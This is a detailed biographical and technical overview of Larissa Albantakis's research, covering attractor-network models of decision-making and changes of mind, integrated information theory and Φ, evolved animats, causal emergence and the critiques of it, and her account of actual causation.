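# Larissa Albantakis: Career and Principal Works on Consciousness and Causation

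## Physics in Munich and models of decision-making in Barcelona, to 2012

Larissa Albantakis is a computational neuroscientist and one of the main developers of integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of consciousness. She is a tenure-track assistant professor of computational psychiatry, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Larissa Albantakis, PhD*, and has led her own research group there since 2022. IIT identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system, made up of cause–effect power, which is how much the present state of some units makes a difference to their possible past and future states. The theory also proposes a way to calculate integrated information (Φ), the amount of this power that belongs to the system as a whole and disappears when the system is cut into parts.

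Albantakis first studied how a network of neurons settles on one option out of several. She took a diploma in physics, roughly a master's degree, at Ludwig-Maximilians University in Munich in 2007, and a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona in 2011. Her supervisor, Gustavo Deco, leads the computational neuroscience group at Pompeu Fabra and also has a background in physics. *Deco, Gustavo*, a profile from ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he is a professor, lists a 1987 thesis on relativistic atomic collisions. Her doctoral research applied detailed neural simulations and dynamical systems theory to decisions in which people have several options and may change their minds, according to a longer University of Wisconsin–Madison biography, also titled *Larissa Albantakis, PhD*. The main results are in papers from 2009, 2011 and 2012.

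### How a network of neurons can choose

All three papers start from the same laboratory task. A viewer watches a cloud of dots and has to report the direction in which some of them drift together while the rest move at random. The percentage of dots that drift together is called the coherence. The direction is fairly obvious at 51.2% coherence, but there is no right answer at 0%. Recordings from monkeys doing the task show that neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, fire faster and faster as the animal watches. Their firing rates correlate with what the animal chooses and how long it takes.

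The simplest models of decision-making treat a decision as a running tally of evidence. *Brain mechanisms for perceptual and reward-related decision-making* (Deco, Rolls and colleagues, 2013), which Albantakis co-wrote, reviews the main versions. In the drift–diffusion model, a single number v tracks the difference in evidence between two options. It changes at each instant by dv = μ dt + σ dW, where μ is the strength of the evidence and σ dW is random noise, and the decision is made when v reaches either an upper bound b or a lower bound −b. The error rate is 1/(1 + e^(2μb/σ²)), so raising the bound makes decisions more accurate but slower. In the race model, each option has its own tally, and the first to reach a threshold determines the choice. The race model is easier to extend to three or more options, because it doesn't rely on the difference between two.

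Neither equation explains how neurons would do the arithmetic. One proposal uses a feedforward network, where activity passes in one direction only. Neurons that respond to rightward motion excite the "right" tally and inhibit the "left" one downstream. Deco's group worked with recurrent networks, which contain loops, so activity can return to where it began. They built on Xiao-Jing Wang's 2002 model, which has two pools of excitatory neurons, one for each direction of motion. Neurons within a pool excite one another strongly, so a rise in activity reinforces itself. Both pools also excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which damps the whole network. When one pool becomes more active than the other, the extra inhibition it triggers suppresses the other pool. This lets the more active pool's activity rise further, until it fires at a high rate and the other at a low one.

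An attractor network is a recurrent network whose activity tends to settle into one of a few stable patterns. Deco and colleagues compare its state to a particle moving over a landscape, with a valley for each choice and hills between them. Once in a valley, the particle stays there unless something knocks it out hard. This stability lets the network hold the choice in short-term memory, through persistent firing, while the body acts on it. Many neurons involved in decisions do show persistent firing of this kind.

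### Two directions or four

Wang's network handled two options. Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen (2008) gave monkeys dot tasks with two or four possible directions. Their paper, *Decision-making with multiple alternatives*, reported that firing in LIP built up from a lower rate when there were four choices, but reached the same level by the end of the decision.

Reproducing this with an attractor network was difficult. Modellers had tuned the competition in earlier networks, which had separate pools, for one particular number of options. But the monkeys met two-choice and four-choice trials in random order, and a brain can hardly readjust its connections in the short gap between trials. Deco and colleagues raise the same difficulty against the feedforward model. Another brain area might send a control signal that resets the network for each trial, but that would only move part of the problem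 to that area.

In *The encoding of alternatives in multiple-choice decision-making*, Albantakis and Deco (2009) looked for a network that needed no such signal. This conference abstract has the same title as their paper that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They extended Wang's design to more pools, strengthened the connections between neighbouring ones, and searched for conditions under which a single set of parameters gave a clean competition for either number of options. Pool size was critical, and the network's capacity to handle both cases grew linearly with the number of neurons in each pool. The finished model reproduced the animals' behaviour and neural activity in every version of the task that Churchland's team had tried. Albantakis and Deco suggested that a brain may benefit from representing each option with a large population of cells.

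*Dynamics of Multiple-Choice Decision Making* (2013), by other modellers, discusses the network alongside a model by Moran Furman and Wang that represents the options along a continuum instead of in separate pools. According to the paper, both models show the typical features of multiple-choice decisions: choices are probabilistic, early evidence counts for more than late evidence, and extra alternatives make decisions slower and less accurate.

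### Changes of mind

Changes of mind seemed to be a bigger problem for attractor networks. In 2009 Arbora Resulaj and colleagues had published an experiment in *Nature* in which people reported the direction of the dots by moving a handle to a left or right target. The dots vanished as soon as the handle left its starting position. Even so, people occasionally started towards one target and then switched to the other. These reversals improved accuracy overall. Corrections of initial mistakes were most common at intermediate difficulty, while switches from right to wrong became steadily more common as the task got harder.

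*Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* (Albantakis and Deco, 2011) argues that a network can reverse a decision because it can cross the decision threshold before it settles into an attractor, a stable state of activity. Once the network has settled, only unusually strong noise could reverse the decision.

Their network had 1,000 neurons, 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory, each connected to all the others. Two pools of 160 excitatory neurons each represented left and right. Every neuron accumulated voltage from its inputs, emitted a spike when the voltage reached a limit, and then reset. The inputs arrived as random spikes, which made the network noisy. Small pools added to the noise because fluctuations average out less in them. At 0% coherence, both pools received 70 Hz of motion input. As coherence increased, one pool received more input and the other less, until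 at 100% one received 140 Hz and the other none.

A trial counted as decided when one pool's firing rate crossed 44 Hz with a lead of at least 10 Hz over the other. The 10 Hz condition excluded the occasional trial in which both pools crossed together, and it made little difference to the results. If the other pool then crossed 44 Hz with the same lead within 380 ms, the trial counted as a change of mind. This limit came from the experiment, in which the dots stayed on the screen until the participant's hand started moving, about 180 ms after the decision. A visual signal takes about another 200 ms to reach LIP, so evidence that played no part in the first decision could still arrive for about 380 ms after it. The motion input in the simulation never switched off, so the time limit restricted the evidence that could change a decision, as the vanishing dots did for the human participants.

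Reversals are possible inside that window because the network is close to a bifurcation, a value of some input at which a stable state appears or disappears. Albantakis and Deco mapped these points with a simplified version of the model that tracks only the average activity of each pool. With input below about 20 Hz, both pools can stay quiet. Above that, the network must reach a decision, with one pool's activity rising as the other's falls. At about 125 Hz a third kind of stable state appears, in which both pools fire at a moderate rate and neither wins. In the full network of spiking neurons, this second bifurcation occurs at about 150 Hz. The simulations that matched the human data ran at 155 Hz.

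The network therefore operates close to the edge of the undecided state, where both pools stay at elevated firing rates for a while. The 44 Hz threshold happens to lie roughly on the boundary between this state and the attractors that represent the choices. A pool can reach the threshold, which counts as the first decision, and then fall back because contrary evidence or a run of noise arrives before the network crosses the boundary. Once the network crosses it, the choice is practically final. The attractors are as stable as previously thought, and the change of mind happens before the network settles into one.

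To check that the position of the bifurcation mattered, they moved the network away from it, resetting the decision threshold each time to keep reaction times and accuracy realistic. Changes of mind became much rarer when they cut the total input to 95 Hz. At 195 Hz, there were too many changes of mind at low coherence, and the network never left the undecided state in most of the hard trials.

At 155 Hz the simulation matched the reaction times and accuracy of Resulaj's participants well. As in the human data, corrections peaked at intermediate coherence and erroneous switches declined as the motion became clearer. The model produced slightly too many corrections and too few erroneous changes, which exaggerated the benefit of changing one's mind. Albantakis and Deco thought a more complex translation of dot coherence into neural input might fix this, but they did not try it. Because they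 had fitted the parameters by hand to the average of three participants, the model's agreement with the data was not a prediction.

Resulaj and colleagues had already fitted the same behaviour with a diffusion model that had a second threshold and an adjustable time limit for changes. Albantakis and Deco acknowledged that the behavioural data could not separate the two explanations. The attractor model has the advantage of using one threshold for both decisions, and it makes predictions about neurons that an experimenter could test. To distinguish the models, Albantakis and Deco proposed showing dots that drift in both directions at once. Going from 10% rightward and 20% leftward to 30% and 40% leaves the difference unchanged, so a model that uses only the difference should produce the same behaviour, provided the experimenter keeps the random fluctuations in the stimulus equal. The same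 change moves the attractor network closer to its bifurcation, which should produce faster, less accurate choices and more changes of mind. Until someone runs such a test, the main evidence that brains work near this bifurcation is that this particular model fits the data there.

### The 2012 experiment

Albantakis then combined her two lines of work, this time with new human data, in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012). She and her colleagues tested 15 young adults in Barcelona and analysed 14, excluding one for very poor accuracy. The participants moved a mouse pointer from the centre of a screen towards one of two or four targets in the corners. Two-choice and four-choice trials came in random order over three sessions, and a fourth session copied the left-or-right layout of the original experiment.

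People were slower with four options than with two, and less accurate at intermediate coherence. When the motion was weak, they made about twice as many initial errors. The frequency of changes of mind did not differ significantly, either for corrections (p = .11) or for switches from right to wrong (p = .20), even though people had more mistakes to correct and more wrong targets to switch to. A null result from 14 people is weak evidence on its own that the two rates are equal. However, the same participants corrected themselves significantly more often in the left-or-right session than in the ordinary two-choice trials, so the measure could detect a difference. Changing one's mind improved final accuracy in both conditions, most at intermediate coherence.

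The simple race model could match the reaction times and first choices but not the changes of mind. With one threshold for both decisions, it produced about ten times too many changes, and more with four options than with two, because each extra accumulator could overtake the first winner late in the trial. When Albantakis and colleagues let the second threshold and the time limit vary freely, the totals were about right, but their dependence on coherence was still wrong. An attractor network with four pools of neurons did much better, though it somewhat overestimated how much four options slow people down. Four targets excite four pools, which raises the shared inhibition and makes it harder for two pools to stay near the threshold at the same time.

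Albantakis and colleagues concluded that the neural representations of the options must inhibit one another, which rules out the independent race as a description of this task. This does not single out the attractor network, because they thought a diffusion model with inhibition between its tallies could probably reproduce the data as well. A crude approximation to such a model already fitted much better than the independent race.

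They also found that people who changed their minds more often tended to respond faster (a correlation of −0.63 between the number of changes and mean reaction time). Changing only the model's threshold was enough to imitate this. A threshold of 37 Hz fitted the group as a whole, 22 Hz the three people with the most changes, and 52 Hz the three with the fewest, while accuracy hardly changed in either the people or the simulation. On this reading, a change of mind requires no special strategy and happens occasionally when a network of this kind has to answer quickly.

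To fit data from untrained people, Albantakis and colleagues also changed the 2009 network, which had modelled monkeys with months of practice. They cut it from 2,000 neurons to 500, which made it noisier and less accurate, and removed the stronger links between neighbouring pools. They suggested that training might recruit more neurons and build those stronger links, which could be tested with recordings before and after practice.

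The paper appeared in August 2012. Its affiliations include both Pompeu Fabra and the Department of Psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, where Albantakis began working that year with Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who originated IIT.

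## Joining Tononi's group: integrated information and evolved artificial brains, 2012 to 2016

The group Albantakis joined in Madison studied sleep and consciousness. Tononi (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a medical degree and psychiatric training from Pisa, a doctorate on sleep regulation, and ten years at the Neurosciences Institute in New York and San Diego. Erik Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, a doctoral thesis from the group, describes large simulations of the visual cortex and thalamus during waking and sleep. Albantakis co-wrote one of these studies, in which the slow brain waves of sleep weakened as the connections between neurons became more selective. This could explain the sharp drop in slow waves during adolescence, which other researchers had attributed to a loss of connections.

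She joined the group as a postdoctoral researcher. Her University of Wisconsin-Madison profile lists the post under computational neuroscience and causal analysis but gives no dates, so it is unclear how long she held it.

IIT was then in its second version. According to a short history in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024), the theory had grown out of a measure of brain complexity. Tononi's 2004 version covered only stationary systems, whose statistics do not change over time. A 2008 version made it possible to calculate integrated information for a system in a particular state.

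### From experience to Φ

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi presented the third version in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, published in May 2014. Masafumi Oizumi also had a post at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Japan. He and Albantakis share first authorship, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison publication list.

Oizumi and colleagues start from experience itself, whereas neuroscientists usually look for brain activity that accompanies reports of experience. They name five properties, called axioms, that they consider self-evident in every experience. They pair each axiom with a postulate, which is a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious.

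| Property of experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Existence: experience undeniably exists | It has mechanisms, such as neurons or logic gates, that are in some state and play a causal role |
| Composition: an experience has many aspects, such as a colour, a shape and a position | Its mechanisms can combine into larger ones |
| Information: each experience differs from others in its own way | The present state of its mechanisms narrows down the system's own possible past and future states |
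| Integration: an experience is a whole | Cutting the system into parts destroys some of that information |
| Exclusion: an experience has definite borders and a definite grain | Of any overlapping sets of units, only the one with the most integrated information counts |

Oizumi and colleagues illustrate integration with the word "SONO" on a page. Seeing it differs from having one experience of "SO" and a separate one of "NO". The axioms do not logically entail the postulates, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as assumptions. Critics have attacked the theory on this point, among others. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, cite objections that the axioms do not justify the measure and that many other measures are possible.

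The calculation is easiest to follow in a system of two units, A and B, which are both on and each copy the other's previous state. The first step is to find the probability that any state of the system leads to any other, which an experimenter could do by putting the system into every possible state and watching what happens next.

The next step is to work out what can be inferred about the system's past and future from each unit's present state. Since A is on, B must have been on one step ago and will be on one step from now. Oizumi and colleagues call the probability distributions over B's past and future states, given A's state, A's cause repertoire and effect repertoire. If A's state is unknown, the chance that B was on, or will be on, is one half. They measure how far each repertoire is from these even odds with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has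 to move from one state to another, multiplied by the number of units that differ between the two states. Here, half the probability moves from "B off" to "B on", so the distance is 0.5 for the past and 0.5 for the future.

Each unit or combination of units has its own score, written as a small φ, which is the smaller of its cause and effect values after subtracting whatever its parts could account for separately. A and B each score 0.5. The pair AB scores zero because it provides no information beyond what A and B provide separately. The system therefore has two concepts, IIT's term for mechanisms with an irreducible cause and effect.

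Φ measures how much the least damaging cut changes these concepts. A cut replaces the connections in one direction with random noise. Cutting the connection from A to B leaves A with no effect inside the system and B with no cause. A concept needs a cause and an effect, so the cut destroys both concepts. Each had a φ of 0.5 and lay at a distance of 1 from pure noise (0.5 for the past plus 0.5 for the future), so each contributes 0.5 × 1 to the loss, for a total of 1. Cutting the connection from B to A causes the same loss, and no cut causes a smaller one, so Φ is 1. Oizumi and colleagues report this value for a simple light detector with the same kind of loop.

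Suppose there is no connection from B to A, so that something outside the system drives A, and A drives B. A cut in the direction from B to A then causes no loss, because there is no connection to break. The smallest possible loss is zero, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any other feedforward network, however large. Oizumi and colleagues compare B to an employee who transcribes a board meeting. The board affects the employee, but the employee is not an integral part of the board because they can't give it feedback.

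In a bigger system, the calculation has to cover every subset of units and every way of cutting each subset. A subset with more Φ than any overlapping subset is called a complex. According to IIT, a complex is conscious, its Φ is the amount of consciousness, and its full set of concepts is the content of the experience. The number of subsets and cuts grows so fast that a full calculation was not feasible beyond about a dozen units, so nobody could compute Φ for a brain.

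Under this definition, the light detector counts as conscious, though only minimally. Its experience would amount to "it is like this rather than not like this", and a temperature sensor with the same wiring would have the same experience. A network can be conscious while all its units are off, provided they could still respond. Oizumi and colleagues also built a recurrent network with a Φ of 0.76 and a larger feedforward network that produced the same outputs from the same inputs for at least four time steps. Only the recurrent network counts as conscious, so according to the theory, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is conscious. Critics later used this result against the theory in the "unfolding argument".

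The support from neuroscience was indirect. In a small network made of three modules, each module formed its own weak complex, while five specialised units wired to one another formed a single complex with high Φ. Oizumi and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum resembles the first network and the cerebral cortex the second, which would explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to consciousness despite having more neurons. They also cite experiments that recorded the brain's electrical response to magnetic pulses. In these recordings, integration broke down in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and recovered along with consciousness. The results fit the theory, but the experiments used practical stand-ins for Φ, and other theories also predict that communication across the cortex matters.

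### Evolving artificial brains

Brains of a few units are small enough for the full calculation. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (December 2014), Albantakis and her colleagues used such brains to ask why evolution would favour integration at all. Albantakis was first author, and her co-authors were Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami of Michigan State University, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, and Tononi.

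An animat is a simulated creature with sensors, motors and a small artificial brain, evolved over many generations to do a task. These animats had two sensors, two motors and up to four hidden units, all either on or off. They lived at the bottom of a world 16 units wide and 36 high, whose left and right edges joined. In each trial, a block drifted down diagonally, and the animat had to move left or right to catch or avoid it, depending on the block's size. The animat was three units wide, with a blind spot between its sensors, so only a block of three units or more could trigger both sensors at once.

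Each run began with 100 animats whose brains had no connections and lasted 60,000 generations. Every animat faced 128 trials, and the more blocks it correctly caught or avoided, the more likely it was to pass on its genome, with random mutations. Albantakis and colleagues did 50 independent runs of each task and calculated Φ every 512 generations along one line of ancestors from each run.

| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average final score | Runs ending with a perfect score | Average correlation of Φ with score |
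|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

The tasks differ mainly in how much an animat must remember. In Task 1, it can recognise a large block from a single moment when both sensors are on, but it needs memory to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can trigger both sensors at once, so the animat must compare successive moments to judge size as well. Task 4 requires it to combine information from at least three time steps.

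Integration rose with the demand for memory. It was not needed for a perfect score in Task 1, where seven of the 13 perfect animats had a Φ of zero and six had integrated brains. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect animats had integrated brains. In Task 4, all eight animats that scored above 90% had integrated brains, and the best animat without one scored 89.8%. Average Φ was significantly higher in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though the animats scored lower. The difference was larger when Albantakis and colleagues compared animats of similar ability, though this comparison used only the seven fittest Task 4 runs.

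They also made Task 1 harder without changing the blocks, using another 50 runs for each variation. With one sensor disabled, Φ rose to about the level of Task 4. It also rose with one motor disabled, because the animat then had to coordinate its movements over several steps. Random sensor errors at a rate of 1% had no effect on average. The 20 runs that coped best with the errors evolved more concepts, but the increase in the size of their complexes was not statistically significant.

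The likely reason is that units connected in loops can together perform functions that no single unit performs, so four units can perform more than four functions. In the best Task 4 animat, for example, two hidden units together formed a concept that an observer could read as "keep going right". Integrated brains were also more varied. Among the animats with perfect scores in Task 1, Albantakis and colleagues counted 341 different sets of internal rules with Φ above zero and only 60 with Φ at zero. This variety lets mutations change a brain without harming its performance, which they thought would help a population adapt when its environment changed.

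The advantage of integration depends on the limit of four hidden units. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of the tasks, given enough units and time steps. The study therefore shows that integration is an efficient way to get memory when units are scarce. Real brains may face a similar limit because neurons and wiring use energy.

The results are not evidence that the animats were conscious. The experiment measured Φ and performance, and inferring experience from a positive Φ requires already accepting IIT. In Task 1, animats with and without integration both scored perfectly, so success at the task doesn't show that Φ corresponds to consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that if IIT is correct, the usefulness of integration could explain why consciousness evolved.

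### When a coarser description scores higher

Both 2014 papers treated the smallest units as the right ones to analyse. But a brain can be described by its neurons, by clusters of neurons or by whole regions, over milliseconds or seconds, and the exclusion postulate allows only one of these levels to count. Albantakis had presented early work on choosing between levels at a 2012 conference, as first author with Hoel and Tononi. The three published "Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro" in 2013, with Hoel as first author.

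The paper, which Hoel's thesis reprints, responds to a familiar argument for reductionism. According to this argument, a system's smallest parts and their interactions fix everything at larger scales, so all the causation must occur among those parts, and adding causes at a larger scale would count the same causes twice. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept that the micro level fixes the macro level and that causes should be counted only once. But they argue that the level to count is the one with the strongest causation, which may be the macro level. They call this causal emergence.

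Their measure is effective information. It is the answer to a simple question: if an experimenter puts a system into each of its n states equally often, how much does the state chosen reveal about the next one? As a formula,

EI = (1/n) Σ D(next state after s ‖ average next state),

where the sum runs over every state s, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The maximum is log₂ n bits, when every state leads reliably to a different successor. Randomness lowers the score, and so does degeneracy, which is when several states lead to the same successor.

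In a system with eight states, suppose seven lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. If all eight starting states are equally likely, so are all eight next states. Starting in any of the first seven states rules out only the eighth as the next state, which gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits of information. Starting in the eighth determines the next state completely, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is (7 × 0.19 + 3)/8, or about 0.54 bits, out of a possible 3.

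Grouping the seven states into one gives a macro system with two states, each of which always leads to itself, so it scores 1 bit out of a possible 1. Grouping lowers the maximum score because it leaves fewer alternatives, but it also hides all the randomness, which here has the larger effect. Causal emergence is the difference between the macro and micro scores, about 0.46 bits.

The paper gives more brain-like examples. Four noisy logic gates scored 1.15 bits individually and 1.55 bits when grouped into two pairs. Nine neuron-like units, in three groups, rose from 0.59 bits to 3.51 when the analysis also combined pairs of time steps. Grouping can raise the score even without randomness, as it did for six fully predictable gates with a lot of degeneracy, which went from 2.43 bits to 3. In a system that is already reliable and has little degeneracy, the micro level scores higher.

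The idea reached a wider public through Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), which credited it to Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rebutted the article in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He objects to how Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi set the probability that the experimenter chooses each state. They make all micro states equally likely when they score the micro level, and all macro states equally likely when they score the macro level. Aaronson argues that the macro probabilities should follow from the micro ones. In the eight-state system, the group of seven would then have a probability of 7/8, and the macro score would fall to 0.54 bits, the same as the micro score. Under this rule, grouping can never raise the score, by a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality.

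The 2013 paper defends the choice as the fair way to compare levels, because an experimenter testing what a macro state does should try all the macro alternatives equally, just as one tries all the micro alternatives at the micro level. In *A primer on causal emergence* (2021), Hoel replied to Aaronson and attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Comolatti and Hoel, without Albantakis or Tononi, later tested more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with every one.

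That result makes it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of effective information. It doesn't settle Aaronson's point, because the whole gain in the eight-state system comes from giving the states different probabilities at the two levels. The macro description is a better guide for someone who can choose between the two macro states at will. Whether it also has more causal power in its own right depends on whether we accept that choice as part of what causation means.

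In 2016 the three, joined by William Marshall, repeated the analysis with Φ in "Can the macro beat the micro? Integrated information across spatiotemporal scales". Effective information measures a system as a whole, regardless of whether cutting it in two would make a difference. Φ also requires the system to be irreducible, and the calculation covers every subset of units at every scale. After grouping, the eight-state system is a single unit with two states. That unit cannot be cut in two, so it cannot form a complex, despite its perfect effective information.

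Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi found that Φ can still peak at a coarser scale in space, in time or in both, typically in systems with a lot of noise or degeneracy. Under IIT, only the scale with the highest Φ counts, so this result makes it an empirical question whether the units relevant to consciousness in the brain are single neurons or clusters of them. The 2016 paper kept the 2013 method of setting macro states, so anyone who shares Aaronson's objection can raise it against these results too.

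## What caused what: work on causation and autonomy, 2017 to 2021

Albantakis's next large project dealt with actual causation, the question of which particular event caused another, rather than what tends to cause what. Neither effective information nor Φ explains why an animat moved left at a particular moment. Effective information averages over everything a system could do, and Φ concerns a system's possible past and future states, whichever of them actually occur.

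Albantakis was motivated partly by the question of free will. She argues that predicting an action is different from identifying what caused it. She was challenging a common argument, summarised by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that free will is an illusion because a chain of neural events precedes every human action, so someone could in principle predict the action from the neurons. The foundation funded a project she led, which aimed to develop a formal way of telling freely chosen actions from others and to test it on simulated agents with small neural networks.

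### An account of single events

Albantakis worked out the method with William Marshall, Hoel and Tononi. They posted *What Caused What?* as a preprint in 2017 and published it in the journal *Entropy* in 2019. Their opening example is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Its engineers can record every parameter and every state of the network and still not know which features of the board caused a particular move.

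The method needs a complete model of a system, including how likely each state is to follow any other. Given two successive states, Albantakis and colleagues take every unit and every group of units in the later state and look for its cause in the earlier one. They measure the strength of a candidate cause in bits:

ρ = log₂ [P(candidate cause, given the later event) / P(candidate cause, given nothing)].

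A similar formula works forwards to measure effects. For a group of units, α is what remains after subtracting whatever its parts account for separately. The actual cause is the candidate with the highest α. If a candidate and a larger one that contains it both have the highest α, the smaller one is the cause.

Their first worked example has two logic gates, OR and AND, and each takes both gates' states as input. OR turns on if at least one gate was on, and AND turns on only if both were. Suppose OR is on and AND is off, written (1,0). One step later, the system is in state (1,0) again.

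Three earlier states could have turned OR on: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). OR was on in two of them, so its being on now raises the probability that it was on before from 1/2 to 2/3. The strength of this link is the log of the ratio, log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The link is equally strong going forwards, because if OR is on, it is certain to be on at the next step, compared with a chance of 3/4 if nothing is known. By the same reasoning, AND's being off before and its being off now have a link of 0.415 bits in each direction. There are no links between the two gates. For example, OR's being on makes AND less likely to be off at the next step, so it can't be a cause of AND's being off.

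There is also a joint cause. If OR is on and AND is off now, the earlier state must have been (1,0) or (0,1), so the probability of (1,0) is 1/2. Treating the gates separately gives 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The joint cause therefore adds log₂((1/2)/(4/9)) = log₂(9/8), or about 0.170 bits. These values match the 0.415 and 0.17 bits in the paper. There is no joint effect, because OR's earlier state alone guarantees that OR is on, and AND's earlier state alone guarantees that AND is off.

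A plain counterfactual test checks whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. Here it identifies the same two single causes, because OR would have stayed off if it had been off, and AND would have stayed on if it had been on. The test gives only a yes or no, and it does not detect the joint link, which depends on the wiring. If the two gates had separate pairs of inputs, each with one input on and one off, the single links would be the same but the joint link would disappear. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the joint link reveals the shared inputs. They concede that joint links can be redundant for prediction, so a sceptic could accept the number calculated for the joint link and still regard it as a fact about wiring, not a further cause.

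The two approaches differ more when a gate has two outside inputs, A and B, and both are on.

| Gate | Cause under the plain test | Cause according to Albantakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Neither, because the other input would have been enough | Either A or B, with nothing to determine which (0.415 bits) |
| AND | A and B, as two separate causes | A and B jointly (2 bits) |
| A gate that turns on when its inputs match | A and B, as two separate causes | A and B jointly (1 bit) |

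Philosophers often illustrate the first two rows with a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose definition is a common standard of comparison, let other events vary within certain rules when they apply the test. They count the lightning and the match as two causes, whether the fire needed both or only one. Albantakis and colleagues allow each event only one cause, though that cause can have several parts. This rule distinguishes fires that needed both events from fires that needed only one, but it implies that in the second case only one event caused the fire and there is no fact about which. Many people would rather say that both did. Albantakis and colleagues put consistency ahead of agreement with everyday judgements, which they think vary with how someone tells the story.

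In the last row, the two approaches disagree because they treat B differently. The plain test is whether the outcome would change if A were off and B stayed on. Albantakis and colleagues average over both states of B with equal weight, and on average A's state makes no difference to whether the inputs match. Aaronson had criticised a similar use of equal weights in the work on causal emergence. The defence here is that how likely an event was beforehand should not affect what it caused. That is plausible for deciding what is a cause, but the strengths in bits would still change under a different weighting.

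The results also depend on what the modeller treats as fixed. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and fires the other gun. The analysis identifies C's action as the cause of the death (0.678 bits), which matches what most people would say. But it also finds that A's loading of the unfired gun has an effect on the death, unless the modeller treats B's decision not to shoot as a fixed background condition.

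So far the method covers only direct causes over a single time step. It has no direct equivalent for some standard puzzles, including those about preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. It also requires transition probabilities for states that may never occur, which researchers can obtain for a small artificial network but not for a brain.

### Where an agent begins and ends

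Saying that an agent caused something, rather than one of its parts or its surroundings, requires deciding where the agent's borders are. Marshall, Albantakis and three colleagues took up this problem in "How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems" (2017). They applied IIT's calculations, which were designed to measure consciousness, to a simple model of the molecules that control cell division in fission yeast. In a new use of these calculations, they looked for borders in the model by searching for a set of components that strongly constrain one another. They suggested that stable borders of this kind are a mark of autonomy and might help to distinguish living things from non-living ones.

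The scale of description also matters. Earlier papers on causal emergence had grouped units by ignoring the differences between them. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, a 2016 preprint by Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi published in 2018, instead groups several units into a box described only by its inputs and outputs, as an engineer might treat a chip. This suits systems whose parts have specialised jobs. As with the earlier groupings, Φ can be higher for the boxes than for the units inside them.

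William Mayner, another member of Tononi's group, was first author of the 2018 paper on PyPhi, with Marshall and Albantakis among his co-authors. PyPhi is a free software toolbox that calculates Φ and the other quantities in IIT, and can also find actual causes in networks of on/off units. It let outside researchers check the published examples and look for counterexamples.

Albantakis and three colleagues combined these pieces in "A macro agent and its actions" (2020). As an example, they used a simulated agent with a small neural network whose Φ was highest at a coarser scale than its individual units. Their new step was to use one set of principles both to identify the agent at that scale and to trace the causes of its actions.

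"Causal reductionism and causal structures" (2021), with Matteo Grasso as first author, presented the argument to neuroscientists in *Nature Neuroscience*. Many neuroscientists assume that explaining why each neuron fired identifies all the causes. Grasso, Albantakis and their colleagues reply that this confuses prediction with causation, and they use a simple model organism to show that a neuron-by-neuron account leaves out joint causes. A reductionist can answer that a full description of the neurons and their connections already includes the joint causes, because they follow from it. Both sides can accept the same calculations and still disagree about whether a joint cause is something additional to the neurons and their connections.

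In a preprint called "Only what exists can cause", Tononi, Albantakis and three others extend the argument to free will. They argue that if IIT is right, a conscious person exists in a fuller sense than the neurons do, and so the person is the true cause of a willed action. The Brains Blog's *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II* cites the preprint as a sign of how much IIT owes to idealism, the philosophical tradition that treats mind as more basic than matter. The simulations show only that an analysis can attribute an action to a group of units. The conclusion about free will also depends on IIT's view of what exists.

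### Same dynamics, different structure

If causation is more than prediction, two systems might be equally predictable and still differ in their causes. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examines all 40,320 reversible systems of three on/off units, in which each of the eight states has exactly one predecessor. It focuses on those that go through all eight states before repeating. As wholes, these systems behave identically. Each state determines the next, and effective information is always 3 bits, the maximum.

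Circuits that go through the same kind of eight-state cycle can be wired very differently. An ordinary three-digit binary counter has no integration, because its last digit flips at every step whatever the other two do. In other circuits, all the units depend on one another. Albantakis and Tononi measured integration with a simplified version of Φ and found a wide range of values. They also compared each reversible system with the one that runs through its states backwards. In more than half of these pairs, the two systems differed in integration, in the total information their parts specified about one another, or in both.

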